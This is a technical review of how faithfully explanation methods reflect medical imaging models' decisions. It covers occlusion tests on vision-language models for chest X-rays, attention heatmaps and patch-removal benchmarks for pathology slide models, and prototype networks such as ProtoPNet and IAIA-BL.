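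Both classifiers passed the localisation tests, beating shuffled maps on every measure. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this as proof that the tests can detect a good map. It does show that the task is possible, but they overstate the contrast with the vision-language models. DenseNet121 placed only 20.9% of its map inside the outline, so the 22% limit is weak evidence about vision-language models in particular. Its hit rate beat the shuffled control by 12.5 points, compared with 17.1 points for gradient-weighted attention in the MedGemma version with five fine-tuned layers. The largest insertion effect in any vision-language model was the same size as DenseNet121's.

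The occlusion results are therefore the more important part of the audit, but they lack a positive control. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the classifiers' maps and their occlusion effects, so it's hard to say how high a faithful map would have scored.

### How far the audit reaches

The grid is coarse, so the occlusion maps may have missed small findings and evidence that crosses several patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan used an even coarser 8-by-8 grid for Qwen3-VL because of memory limits.

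The grey filling could also have produced some of the negative correlations. A mid-grey square stands out much more on the black background of an X-ray than on tissue of a similar shade, so hiding background might disturb the model most, while a sensible heatmap would be bright over the body. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and never got a positive correlation, so the grey filling is less likely to be the main cause. The near-zero result for RISE is also a reason for caution, because RISE and occlusion both hide parts of the image and ought to agree. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this result to the models' weak response to random masking. If the response is that weak, the effects of single patches may be noisy as well, although noise alone would pull a correlation towards zero, not below it.

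All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the questions asked only whether a finding was present. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose attention weights outsiders usually can't inspect.

A model with an unfaithful attention map may still base its answer on the disease. CheXagent does not make its attention available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared hiding the radiologist's box with hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was close to zero. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box reduced the model's preference for its answer much more, by 0.57 with grey filling and 0.69 with blurring. The model apparently used the right region on VinDr-CXR but not on PadChest, which a developer could find out without a heatmap.

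A second study from 2026 avoids the main weakness of overlap tests. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and Sinha (2026) edited the region that an expert had marked and kept only the questions where the model's answer depended on it. For those questions, the marked region shows what the model used as well as where the disease is, so a map that misses it is unfaithful. They tested eleven heatmap methods on six open models, with both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning, and the existing methods often failed to find the evidence. Their own method, MedFocus, did substantially better, so the poor results may be due more to the usual ways of drawing maps than to the models.

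## Attention heatmaps over pathology slides

A scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Shrinking it to the size of a small X-ray would erase the cells that pathologists look at, so developers cut it into patches at high magnification. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) got an average of about 10,500 patches per slide. The diagnosis usually applies to the whole slide, because outlining the tumour on every training slide would take pathologists far too long.

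Multiple instance learning trains on such labels by treating each slide as a bag of patches that needs only one label. In its original form, a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is, which suits the search for a metastasis (cancer that has spread from elsewhere). Newer models drop that rule so they can also predict mutations or survival, which may depend on many patches together.

### From ten thousand patches to one prediction

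A typical model begins with an encoder that turns each patch into an embedding. Other researchers have already trained the encoder on a large collection of tissue images, so developers usually freeze its weights and train only the rest of the model. A pooling step combines the patch embeddings into one embedding for the slide, and a prediction head, often a single linear layer, converts that into a score.

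Ilse, Tomczak and Welling introduced attention pooling in 2018. The gated version, which Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, used, works as follows:

uⱼ = q·(tanh(Vzⱼ) ⊙ σ(Uzⱼ))

aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(uᵢ)

Z = Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is the embedding of patch j, V and U are learned matrices, q is a learned vector, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The simpler version leaves out the σ term. The vector q acts as a query, but it is the same for every slide. The slide embedding Z is the attention-weighted average of the patch embeddings, and a heatmap shows each weight aⱼ at its patch's position on the slide.

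These weights look more like an explanation than a vision transformer's weights do. There is one weight per patch, rather than 144 sets of weights to combine, and each embedding contains only the content of its own patch. The 2019 evidence against attention as explanation was weakest for this kind of model, which applies a single attention step to unmixed inputs.

The maps also often mark the tumour. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides on which pathologists have outlined the metastases. The weights of a standard attention-pooling model separated tumour patches from the rest with an AUPRC of 0.932. Attention rollout on TransMIL, a transformer-based model, reached only 0.282, although the model classified the slides almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999).

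Attention pooling can do badly on this measure in other kinds of image too. In *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026) applied it to CT scans, treating each cross-section as one instance. On chest scans for blood clots in the lung, the existing methods located the affected cross-sections with an AUROC of at most 0.69. A fixed bell curve centred on the middle of the scan reached 0.78 without using the image. Training the attention to follow a bell curve whose position depends on the scan raised the score to 0.87, though Harvey and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the highlighted cross-sections caused the prediction.

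### What the pooling weights leave out

As in a vision transformer, the attention weights have no sign and are not specific to a class. This matters more on a slide, which often contains evidence both for and against a prediction. Hense and colleagues give the example of predicting survival, where a strong immune response suggests a longer life and an aggressive growth pattern suggests a shorter one.

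The weights also reveal little about interactions between patches. A mutation may change the tumour, the tissue around it and apparently healthy tissue, and a model may need all three to detect the mutation. TransMIL can use such combinations because it mixes information between patches before pooling, but a patch's weight then no longer reflects that patch alone.

Hense and colleagues measured these omissions on bags of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported each label. In one task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 counted for the label and 5, 7 and 9 against it. A standard attention-pooling model performed the task well (AUROC 0.97). They scored each explanation on how well it ranked supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest. Attention got 0.45, hardly better than random scores at 0.42, while layer-wise relevance propagation got 0.91.

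That comparison puts attention at a disadvantage, because half the score depends on identifying opposing digits, which unsigned weights can't do. Chraki and colleagues scored a related task with and without opposing digits. In that task, the label depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. Attention found the supporting digits about as well as a perturbation method did (0.868 and 0.879). When opposing digits also counted, attention fell to 0.531, while the perturbation method scored 0.877. At least in this task, attention failed mainly because its weights are unsigned.

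### Removing patches instead of covering them

With multiple instance learning, a developer can delete a patch by leaving it out of the bag, whereas a deletion test on an X-ray usually requires filling in the deleted region. The model accepts the smaller bag because slides contain different numbers of patches, and the other embeddings don't change because the encoder processes each patch separately.

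The objection about unnatural images still partly applies. A slide that has lost its tumour but kept the surrounding tissue, or one reduced to 1% of its patches, is unlike anything in the training data. The objection is stronger for MambaMIL, which processes the patches as a sequence, because removing one changes which patches follow each other. But these problems seem minor compared with those caused by placing a grey square in the middle of a lung image.

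Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, turned this into a standard test, which they call patch flipping. They rank a slide's patches by their heatmap scores, divide them into 100 groups and remove one group at a time, recording the model's output f after each step. They do this once from the highest-ranked group down and once from the lowest-ranked group up. Each order gives an area under the curve, and the difference between the areas is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

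AUPC = (1/100) Σₘ f(Xₘ), for m = 0 to 100

SRG = AUPC(lowest first) − AUPC(highest first)

Xₘ is the slide after m removals. Suppose the model gives a slide a 0.9 probability of cancer. If the average probability over all steps is 0.8 when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first and 0.3 when the highest-ranked are removed first, the SRG is the difference, 0.5. A random ranking gives about the same average in both directions, so its SRG is close to zero. If removing any patches lowers the probability, both averages fall, which makes their difference easier to interpret than a single deletion score.

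### xMIL, the forerunner

The same group had already run a one-sided version of this test in 2024, removing patches only in order from highest-ranked to lowest. Hense and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to these models because they wanted explanations that have a sign, take account of the other patches in the bag, and rank patches by their effect. Their method treats the attention weights as constants and divides the class score among the patches. For attention pooling with a linear head, a patch's share is its contribution aⱼ(w·zⱼ), where w holds the head's weights for the class.

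The table shows the area under the curve for correctly classified slides, and a lower area is better. "Single patch" is a perturbation method that gives the model a bag of one patch and uses the output as that patch's score.

| Model | Task | Random | Attention | Single patch | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | Metastasis | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Attention pooling | Lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
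| Attention pooling | HPV infection | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Attention pooling | TP53 mutation | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TransMIL | Metastasis | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| TransMIL | Lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| TransMIL | HPV infection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TransMIL | TP53 mutation | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Relevance propagation did best in every row. Attention did much better than random order on TP53 mutations with both models, so Hense and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that it was not faithful outside the simple task of finding metastases. But attention was close to useless for infection with HPV, a virus that causes some head and neck cancers.

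One HPV slide shows why it matters to distinguish evidence for infection from evidence against it, and to consider patches in context. The model wrongly classified an infected tumour as uninfected, with a score near zero. Relevance propagation marked the tumour's border as evidence for infection and its interior as stronger evidence against, which accounts for the error. A pathologist found a high density of immune cells at the border, a known sign of HPV. The single-patch method, which scores each patch alone, gave every patch between 0.95 and 0.97, indicating infection, even though the model had classified the whole slide as uninfected.

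### The benchmark of March 2026

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues extended the comparison to ten datasets. Four were for the same classification tasks as in 2024. Two were for regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, either the activity of the gene AURKA or a score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a defect in DNA repair. The other four were for predicting survival in breast, brain, kidney and colorectal cancer. For each dataset, they combined two encoders (UNI2 and Virchow2) with three kinds of pooling (attention pooling, TransMIL and MambaMIL), which made 60 settings in total.

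A regression model's heatmap needs a reference value to be interpretable, because a patch can only be evidence that the predicted value is higher or lower than some other value. For HRD, the model was retrained to predict the difference from the clinical cutoff of 42.

They computed heatmaps with six methods, added a random ranking as a control, and ranked all seven by SRG on every test slide, with 1 as the best rank.

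| Method | Score of a patch | Has a sign | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patch | Output for a bag with only that patch | Usually not | 1.8 |
| Relevance propagation | Its share of the output | Yes | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a baseline | Yes | 2.8 |
| Gradient × input | Its embedding times the gradient | Yes | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| Attention | Its attention weight, or rollout for TransMIL | No | 4.4 to 5.9 |
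| Squared gradients | The squared gradient | No | 4.4 to 5.9 |

The seven ranks on each slide add up to 28, so the random ranking must have averaged roughly 5 to 6.6, not far behind the three weakest methods. Pairwise comparisons gave the same grouping, with the top three methods well ahead of the others and attention in the same group as random order.

The ranking depended most on the kind of pooling and little on the encoder. The single-patch method did best with attention pooling and MambaMIL, and relevance propagation did best with TransMIL. For kidney cancer survival with TransMIL, for example, relevance propagation had a mean rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for both the single-patch method and integrated gradients. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend choosing the method by the kind of pooling, but repeating the test for each new application.

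Their own earlier results support that advice. In the 2024 study, integrated gradients did no better than random order on TransMIL for three of the four tasks, and only slightly better for metastases. In the 2026 study, it was among the top three methods overall. The change of encoders between the studies may partly explain the difference, but a developer who relied on only one study would have judged the method differently depending on which one it was.

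Attention was more competitive in classification than in regression or survival prediction. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest that simple explanations may be enough for simpler tasks. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, and this probably contributes to the difference. It matters little in detecting metastases, where most of the decisive patches count in favour. In survival prediction, patches that strongly suggest a long life may get as much attention as those that suggest a short one. Removing both early moves the predicted risk in opposite directions, so the SRG stays near zero even if the model used all of those patches.

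Attention therefore ranks lower on the benchmark partly because its weights don't show whether a patch raised or lowered the model's prediction. Deletion tests on single scans penalise attention for the same reason. A poor rank doesn't mean that the highlighted patches had no influence.

### Whether the test favours single-patch scores

The patch-flipping test may favour the single-patch method, because both run the model on incomplete slides. When the lowest-ranked patches are removed first, the last bag before the empty one contains only the top 1% of patches. The single-patch method ranks patches highest when they give a high output by themselves, so it should do well at that end of the curve.

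This bias is probably not the main reason for the ranking. Relevance propagation removes nothing, yet it beat the single-patch method on TransMIL and roughly matched it in classification. In the 2024 results for TP53 mutations with TransMIL, even attention did better than the single-patch method. The bias may still explain some of the single-patch method's clear lead in regression and with MambaMIL.

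In an attention-pooling model, the single-patch score doesn't depend on the attention weights, because a patch alone in its bag gets a weight of 1. With a linear head, the score is the patch's value along the class direction. For most tasks, then, these values, which attention maps leave out, were a better guide to the model's output than the attention weights.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also tested the heatmaps without removing patches, using four breast cancer slides with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points in the tissue. They trained TransMIL to predict a gene's total activity in regions of up to 10 by 10 patches, then compared the heatmaps with the measurements for individual patches, which the model was not given. For the gene FASN, heatmaps from the three leading methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four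 slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 to 0.64. Attention had consistently lower correlations for both genes.

This check measures agreement with biology, so strictly it tests plausibility. It also covers only four slides and two genes, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues chose genes that a model could predict reasonably well. But it supports the same ranking with a different method, so the ranking is less likely to be an artifact of patch flipping.

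All the methods score patches one at a time, so none of them can show that two patches mattered only in combination.

### Cutting out the tumour

Patch flipping compares heatmaps, but a developer can also test the effect of a kind of tissue directly, without a heatmap. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIPPO, a tool that removes a region to test whether it is necessary for the model's prediction, and keeps only that region or adds it to another slide to test whether it is sufficient.

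Researchers trained attention-pooling models to find breast cancer metastases in CAMELYON16, using six encoders. The best model with the UNI encoder had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on the test slides. They then took the slides with metastases and removed every patch that overlapped the pathologists' tumour outlines. A model that relied on the tumour should have classified all of these slides as negative. The UNI model did so for only 73% of them, and for 59% of those that had contained large metastases. The models with the CTransPath and Virchow2 encoders were less accurate on the original slides, but classified 92% of the altered ones as negative.

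When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed a margin of tissue around the tumour as well as the tumour itself, the UNI model became more likely to give the correct answer, and wider margins increased the effect. Some of the model's evidence therefore probably came from tissue next to the tumour. That evidence may be legitimate, since a tumour changes its surroundings and a few tumour cells may lie outside the outlines. But relying on it is a concern for small metastases, which may have changed the tissue around them very little. Neither the model's accuracy nor an attention map that was bright over the tumour would have revealed this reliance.

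In the 2026 recurrence study, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used HIPPO on models that predict ROR-P, a risk score for breast cancer recurrence that normally requires a gene-activity test. Attention maps of high-risk slides mostly highlighted the tumour, but some were diffuse and inconclusive. Removing the tumour significantly lowered the predicted probability of high risk with all 14 encoders. Keeping only the tumour made no significant difference with seven encoders and slightly raised the probability with most of the others.

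They conclude that the tumour is necessary for a high-risk prediction and, in most models, sufficient. But "necessary" is a strong word for some encoders. Removing the tumour lowered the predicted risk by between 0.12 and 1.77 standard deviations, depending on the encoder, and a model at the lower end evidently relied mostly on something other than the tumour.

### Building the explanation into the model

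Some researchers change the model so that its own scores are better explanations. The additive models that Javed and colleagues proposed in 2022 apply the prediction head to each weighted patch separately and add up the results:

s = Σⱼ φ(aⱼzⱼ)

where φ is the head. Each term is that patch's exact contribution to the class score, with a sign and for a particular class. Hense and colleagues call such explanations faithful by design and therefore left these models out of their tests on slides. (With a linear φ, this is ordinary attention pooling, so a developer who already has such a model can get the same scores by multiplying each weight by the patch's value.)

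An additive model can't use much interaction between patches, so it may be less accurate. On the digit task with opposing evidence, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for ordinary attention pooling. On a task where digits counted only if a neighbouring number was also in the bag, it was 0.77 compared with 0.88. The loss was smaller on real slides. In the comparison by Chraki and colleagues, the additive model's AUROC was 0.005 to 0.030 lower on four datasets, and its balanced accuracy was about the same on a fifth. For many diagnostic tasks, that loss of accuracy could be acceptable in exchange for knowing each patch's exact contribution.

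CAR-MIL, which Chraki and colleagues published in September 2026, adds a second attention module during training. Both modules use the same embeddings and head. The training loss favors a correct prediction from the main module and a different one from the second, while keeping their attention scores close. The main module's attention map should then show evidence for the diagnosis, and the second module's map should show evidence against it.

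On the digit tasks, this largely supplied the missing sign, raising the combined score for supporting and opposing digits from 0.615 to 0.846 on one task and from 0.531 to 0.897 on the other. But the single-patch method reached 0.785 and 0.877 on the ordinary model without retraining. On slides, CAR-MIL was about as accurate as ordinary attention pooling or somewhat better. For TP53 mutations, its AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.740 for attention pooling, although results varied by about 0.04 between training runs.

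Chraki and colleagues also removed patches in order of importance. The model's confidence fell smoothly with CAR-MIL, but with ordinary attention it sometimes rose again. They ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two maps, so the test compares a signed score with an unsigned one. Comparing CAR-MIL with relevance propagation on the ordinary model would show whether CAR-MIL's special training is worthwhile.

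Another fix adds a significance test to the heatmap without changing the model. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) compare each high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue and calculate how likely a difference that large would be by chance. An ordinary test would be invalid because the data being tested also determine which patches are compared. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating the probability only over possible data that would have led to the same choice of patches.

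The method was tested on CAMELYON16 slides from one hospital, with only large metastases included. On normal slides, 3.7% of 297 high-attention patches differed significantly from normal tissue, close to the test's 5% false-alarm rate. On tumour slides, 57.0% of 1,962 high-attention patches differed significantly. The other 43% may have been normal tissue that received a high attention weight, or the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference.

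The test shows that a patch is unusual, but not that the model used it. A patch with a fold or a pen mark could differ significantly from normal tissue, and so could a tumour patch that barely affects the output. The test may help a pathologist decide which bright regions to examine more closely, but it can't replace a removal test.

### Biomarker claims read off a heatmap

Researchers also use these heatmaps to look for new biomarkers. They train a model to predict a mutation or survival from slides, then describe what the highlighted patches have in common. If the heatmap shows attention, the benchmark results undermine this approach, because attention did worst on regression and survival tasks. A pattern that recurs in high-attention patches might raise the predicted risk, lower it, or barely affect it.

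A faithful map removes that problem but still gives only a location. *CPathOGen* (2026) notes that knowing where a model focuses doesn't reveal which feature of the tissue influenced it. A single patch may contain large nuclei, immune cells and an unusual stain. *CPathOGen* and *SCALE* (2026) therefore use image generators to change the tissue's appearance and measure how the prediction responds. *SCALE* does this for whole slides across six cancer types. With both approaches, the model may react to flaws in the generated tissue, a difficulty that removing patches avoids.

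In the recurrence study, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched for patches that were sufficient to raise the predicted risk. They inserted patches from five high-risk slides into five low-risk ones and kept those that raised the prediction most. The resulting 120 patches, about 2 square millimetres of tissue, also raised the predicted risk in other slides and other models. They showed irregular nuclei, dividing cells, dead tissue and few immune cells, which pathologists already associate with aggressive tumours. This is encouraging evidence about the models, but it isn't a new biomarker. The researchers caution that HIPPO identifies the causes of the model's prediction, not of the disease.

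Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found that a single model for detecting HPV infection may use several strategies. They counted the cells of each type in the most relevant 10% of patches on each infected slide. In one group of slides, the relevant patches contained many immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of infection. In another, the immune cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV tumours often grow there, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil. In a third group, the relevant patches consisted mostly of tumour cells. Five of its slides showed none of the usual signs of HPV, so the model may have used a pattern that pathologists don't know. The dataset had only 42 infected slides, so this hypothesis needs to be tested on other patients.

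The tonsil is an example of a confounder, a factor that occurs together with the biomarker and can stand in for it. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found that confounding is common. Across several cancers and types of model, biomarkers in the training data were strongly linked to one another and to clinical features. Models could not isolate the effect of one biomarker, and their accuracy varied considerably with the status of the others.

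If two mutations usually occur together and only one of them changes the tissue, a model trained to predict the other will rely on those changes. A faithful heatmap will highlight them, but it can't show which mutation caused them. To separate the two, researchers need patients who have one mutation without the other. The University of Warwick, where Dawood led the analysis, advises against replacing molecular testing with such models until more robust evaluation standards are in place.

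## Similarity scores, prototypes and retrieved cases

Heatmaps mark places in the image being diagnosed, while explanations by similarity compare it with images from other patients, such as an earlier case of pneumothorax with a similarity score of 0.93. Radiologists will probably find this familiar, because they often look up comparable images when a case is difficult. How much the score explains depends on whether the network used it to reach the diagnosis.

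### Three uses of a similarity score

In case retrieval, the classifier first produces its probability of 0.88, and the software then searches an archive for the X-rays whose embeddings are closest to the new one. If the hospital deleted the archive, the probability would still be 0.88, so the retrieved cases can't be the reason for it. If the search uses the classifier's own embeddings, the cases show at most which X-rays the network represents in nearly the same way.

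A developer can also describe a case by its similarity to a few fixed reference cases, for example 0.93 to a typical pneumothorax, 0.90 to a lung with a chest drain and 0.41 to a healthy lung. These three scores summarise an embedding that may contain 768 numbers, all of which the classifier can use. Two X-rays could therefore have the same three scores but get different diagnoses.

Only in prototype networks are the similarities part of the decision, because changing one of them changes the class score. (Attention also computes similarities, between queries and keys, but only to set its weights.)

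### From distances to a diagnosis

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed to identify bird species. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as one of these embeddings. The network measures the squared distance d between the prototype and every embedding in the grid, and converts each distance into a similarity score:

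s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score in the grid, so one closely matching region is enough to produce a high score. It then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these highest scores. In the first stage of training, the weight is 1 for prototypes of that class and −0.5 for all others.

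Suppose that a network of this kind has three prototypes and examines our patient's X-ray, with ε = 0.0001 and the weights still at 1 and −0.5:

| Prototype | Class of the prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Contribution to the pneumothorax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim of air | Pneumothorax | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chest drain | Pneumothorax | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Normal lung at the chest wall | No pneumothorax | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.35 |

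The contributions add up to a class score of 1.67 for pneumothorax. The same similarities give a score of −0.31 for no pneumothorax, and a softmax converts the two scores into a probability of 0.88 for pneumothorax. The table shows that resemblance to the drain contributed about four times as much as resemblance to the rim of air. Unlike attention weights, these contributions have a sign, are specific to the diagnosis and add up exactly to its score.

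The similarity scores are harder to interpret. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype for the head of its own species and 1.447 on one for the head of another sparrow species. These scores are not percentages, since a perfect match scores 9.2 when ε = 0.0001. The score falls steeply as soon as the distance is above zero.

Training has three stages. The network first learns its embeddings and prototypes together. One extra term lowers the training loss when each image has an embedding close to a prototype of the correct class, and another raises it when embeddings lie close to prototypes of other classes. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding from a training image of the same class, so that it can display the prototype as part of a real image. Finally, the software adjusts the weights of the last layer. Chen and colleagues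 used ten prototypes for each class, and their network was about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes.

### Prototypes for mammograms and chest X-rays

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to masses in mammograms. Their network classifies the edge of a mass, called its margin, as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with thin lines radiating outwards). Radiologists use the same categories, and a spiculated margin suggests cancer. The dataset had 1,136 images of 484 patients, but Barnett and colleagues excluded images with two other margin types, which left 516 for training and testing.

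An ordinary ProtoPNet seemed to learn the task, but its maps often highlighted tissue outside the mass. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant parts of the margin in 30 images, and Barnett and colleagues penalized prototypes that responded elsewhere. They also averaged the highest 5% of similarities (9 of the 196 positions in a 14 by 14 grid) instead of keeping only the highest.

| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network with Grad-CAM |
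|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of highlighted pixels inside the mass | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Share inside the relevant part of the margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The test set had only 78 images, so the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The differences in the second row are much larger, but Barnett and colleagues trained IAIA-BL to keep its maps inside the radiologists' marks, so a high score in that row shows mainly that the training worked. Like other overlap measures, this score measures plausibility.

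The network then predicts cancer from the three margin scores alone. It adds −16 times the circumscribed score, −10 times the indistinct score and +6 times the spiculated score, then applies a sigmoid to the sum. On 75 images, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted network and 0.91 for radiologists. The simpler calculation therefore seems to lower performance only modestly, though the confidence intervals are wide.

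Even so, 59% of the highlighted pixels lay outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) notes that IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin, or even the whole mass, leaving the detailed analysis to the user. It adds prototypes at several scales so that some can represent fine details.

Variation in the size of findings is also a problem in chest X-rays, where one may be a small nodule and another may fill half a lung. XProtoNet (2021) predicts an occurrence map for each prototype, marking where the finding might be and how far it extends. According to the survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), it then combines similarity over that whole region instead of relying on the single best match. Another survey, *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022), reports that XProtoNet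 diagnosed chest diseases better than the leading models of the time on a large public dataset.

### Alike in what respect?

A high similarity score shows that two embeddings are close, but not which property of the images made them close. In our table, the software tells the user that the drain prototype mattered by displaying part of a training image containing a drain. That image part also has a certain brightness, sharpness and position, and the network may have matched any of these.

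Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image parts that a ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They trained three networks on bird photographs, then altered correctly classified test images so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original image but the stomach in the altered one, with an even higher score. The networks still identified the species correctly, so a user would have seen a correct answer explained by a match between different body parts.

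The other experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is closer to what happens in hospitals, where nobody is likely to add such noise to an X-ray. They saved the training images of half the bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. After training, the networks matched compressed test images to sensible prototypes. When the researchers used uncompressed versions of the same images, the similarity scores fell sharply, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently used the artefacts to identify the species, but the artefacts weren't visible in the displayed prototypes.

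Something similar could happen if one hospital supplied most of the pneumothorax X-rays and stored them in its own format. A prototype might look like a rim of air, and the new X-ray might have one in the same place, but the similarity score could come partly from the file format. The explanation would be plausible, and a radiologist would have no way to find the fault. Hoffmann and colleagues think the problem is more serious in medical imaging than in bird photographs, where people easily notice a bad match.

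They demonstrate both effects mainly with individual examples, so it is harder to judge how often a prototype misleads in practice. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a separate explanation for each prototype that a ProtoPNet has learned.

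### The highlighted region may not have produced the score

ProtoPNet also draws a heatmap for each prototype by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the image, and it highlights the best-matching area. This assumes that each embedding in the grid describes the part of the image at the same position.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove that a heatmap can highlight a part of the image that did not affect the network's output. Their counterexample is a network with two convolutional layers. In each filter, the top left weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The first layer therefore shifts the image one pixel down and to the right, and the second shifts it again while reducing its size. Given a 3 by 3 image with a single bright pixel at the top left, the network produces a 2 by 2 grid in which only the bottom right cell is active. The enlarged heatmap highlights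 the bottom right of the image, which had no influence on that cell.

A real network is unlikely to learn exactly these filters, but the networks commonly used in ProtoPNet have many layers, and each embedding in the final grid can depend on the whole image. On our patient's X-ray, the embedding at the rim of air might match a prototype because of information from the drain.

The amount of mixing depends on the architecture. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) took several classifiers of everyday photographs and applied each one's final layer separately to every embedding in the grid. In two transformer-based networks, at least one background embedding predicted the object's class in about 90% of images. When he hid the object, the figure fell to between 36% and 38%. Much of the information in those background embeddings had therefore come from the object. In three convolutional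 networks, which are closer to those in the original ProtoPNet, the figure was 35% to 55% with the object visible and fell less when it was hidden. Prototype heatmaps may therefore be less reliable for vision transformers than for convolutional networks.

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a set of axioms, one of which requires the parts to add up to the whole. The class score is a weighted sum of similarities, so listing those similarities explains it correctly. (They recommend dropping the logarithm so that the class score is also a weighted sum of the distances.) The heatmaps, however, violate several of the axioms. For example, they can give importance to pixels that had no effect, and their values don't add up to the distance they are meant to explain.

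To repair the maps, their method, ProtoPFaith, estimates each pixel's Shapley value, which is the pixel's average effect on the distance over all orders in which pixels could be added. An exact calculation would take far too long for an image, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation that needs relatively few runs of the network.

They compared ProtoPNet's original maps with Shapley maps on the training images from which the prototypes came. The distance between each of these images and its prototype is zero, and it should grow quickly when the important pixels are removed. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the growth score was 8.8 when they removed pixels in the order of the Shapley map and 0.001 in the order of the original map. The original maps also did more than a thousand times worse on images of birds and dogs. Shapley values have some advantage in this test because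 their definition also involves removing pixels. But a score of 0.001 means that the pixels ProtoPNet highlighted hardly affected the similarity.

On the pneumonia X-rays, almost all the original prototype maps highlighted the background. The Shapley maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine, and they covered much of the image. Wolf and colleagues concede that the Shapley maps are harder to interpret. A small, neat highlight would be more plausible but less faithful if the prototype really represents most of the X-ray.

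The chest X-ray network was weak, with a balanced accuracy of 73% that varied by about 11 points between runs, so a better one might have learned more specific prototypes. Another network reached a balanced accuracy of 80% even though all the prototypes of a class had collapsed into nearly the same vector. A clinician who saw several matching prototypes from that network would think there were several pieces of evidence when there was only one.

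### Cosine similarity and arbitrary scaling

Retrieval systems often use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It depends on the scale of each axis, which may be arbitrary.

Two X-rays with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If a classifier multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 1 and adds the results, their class scores are 3 and 2. Multiplying the first number in every embedding by 10 and reducing its weight from 2 to 0.2 leaves every patient's class score and diagnosis unchanged. But the two embeddings become (10, 1) and (10, 0), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.995, so the same X-rays now score as almost identical instead of moderately similar.

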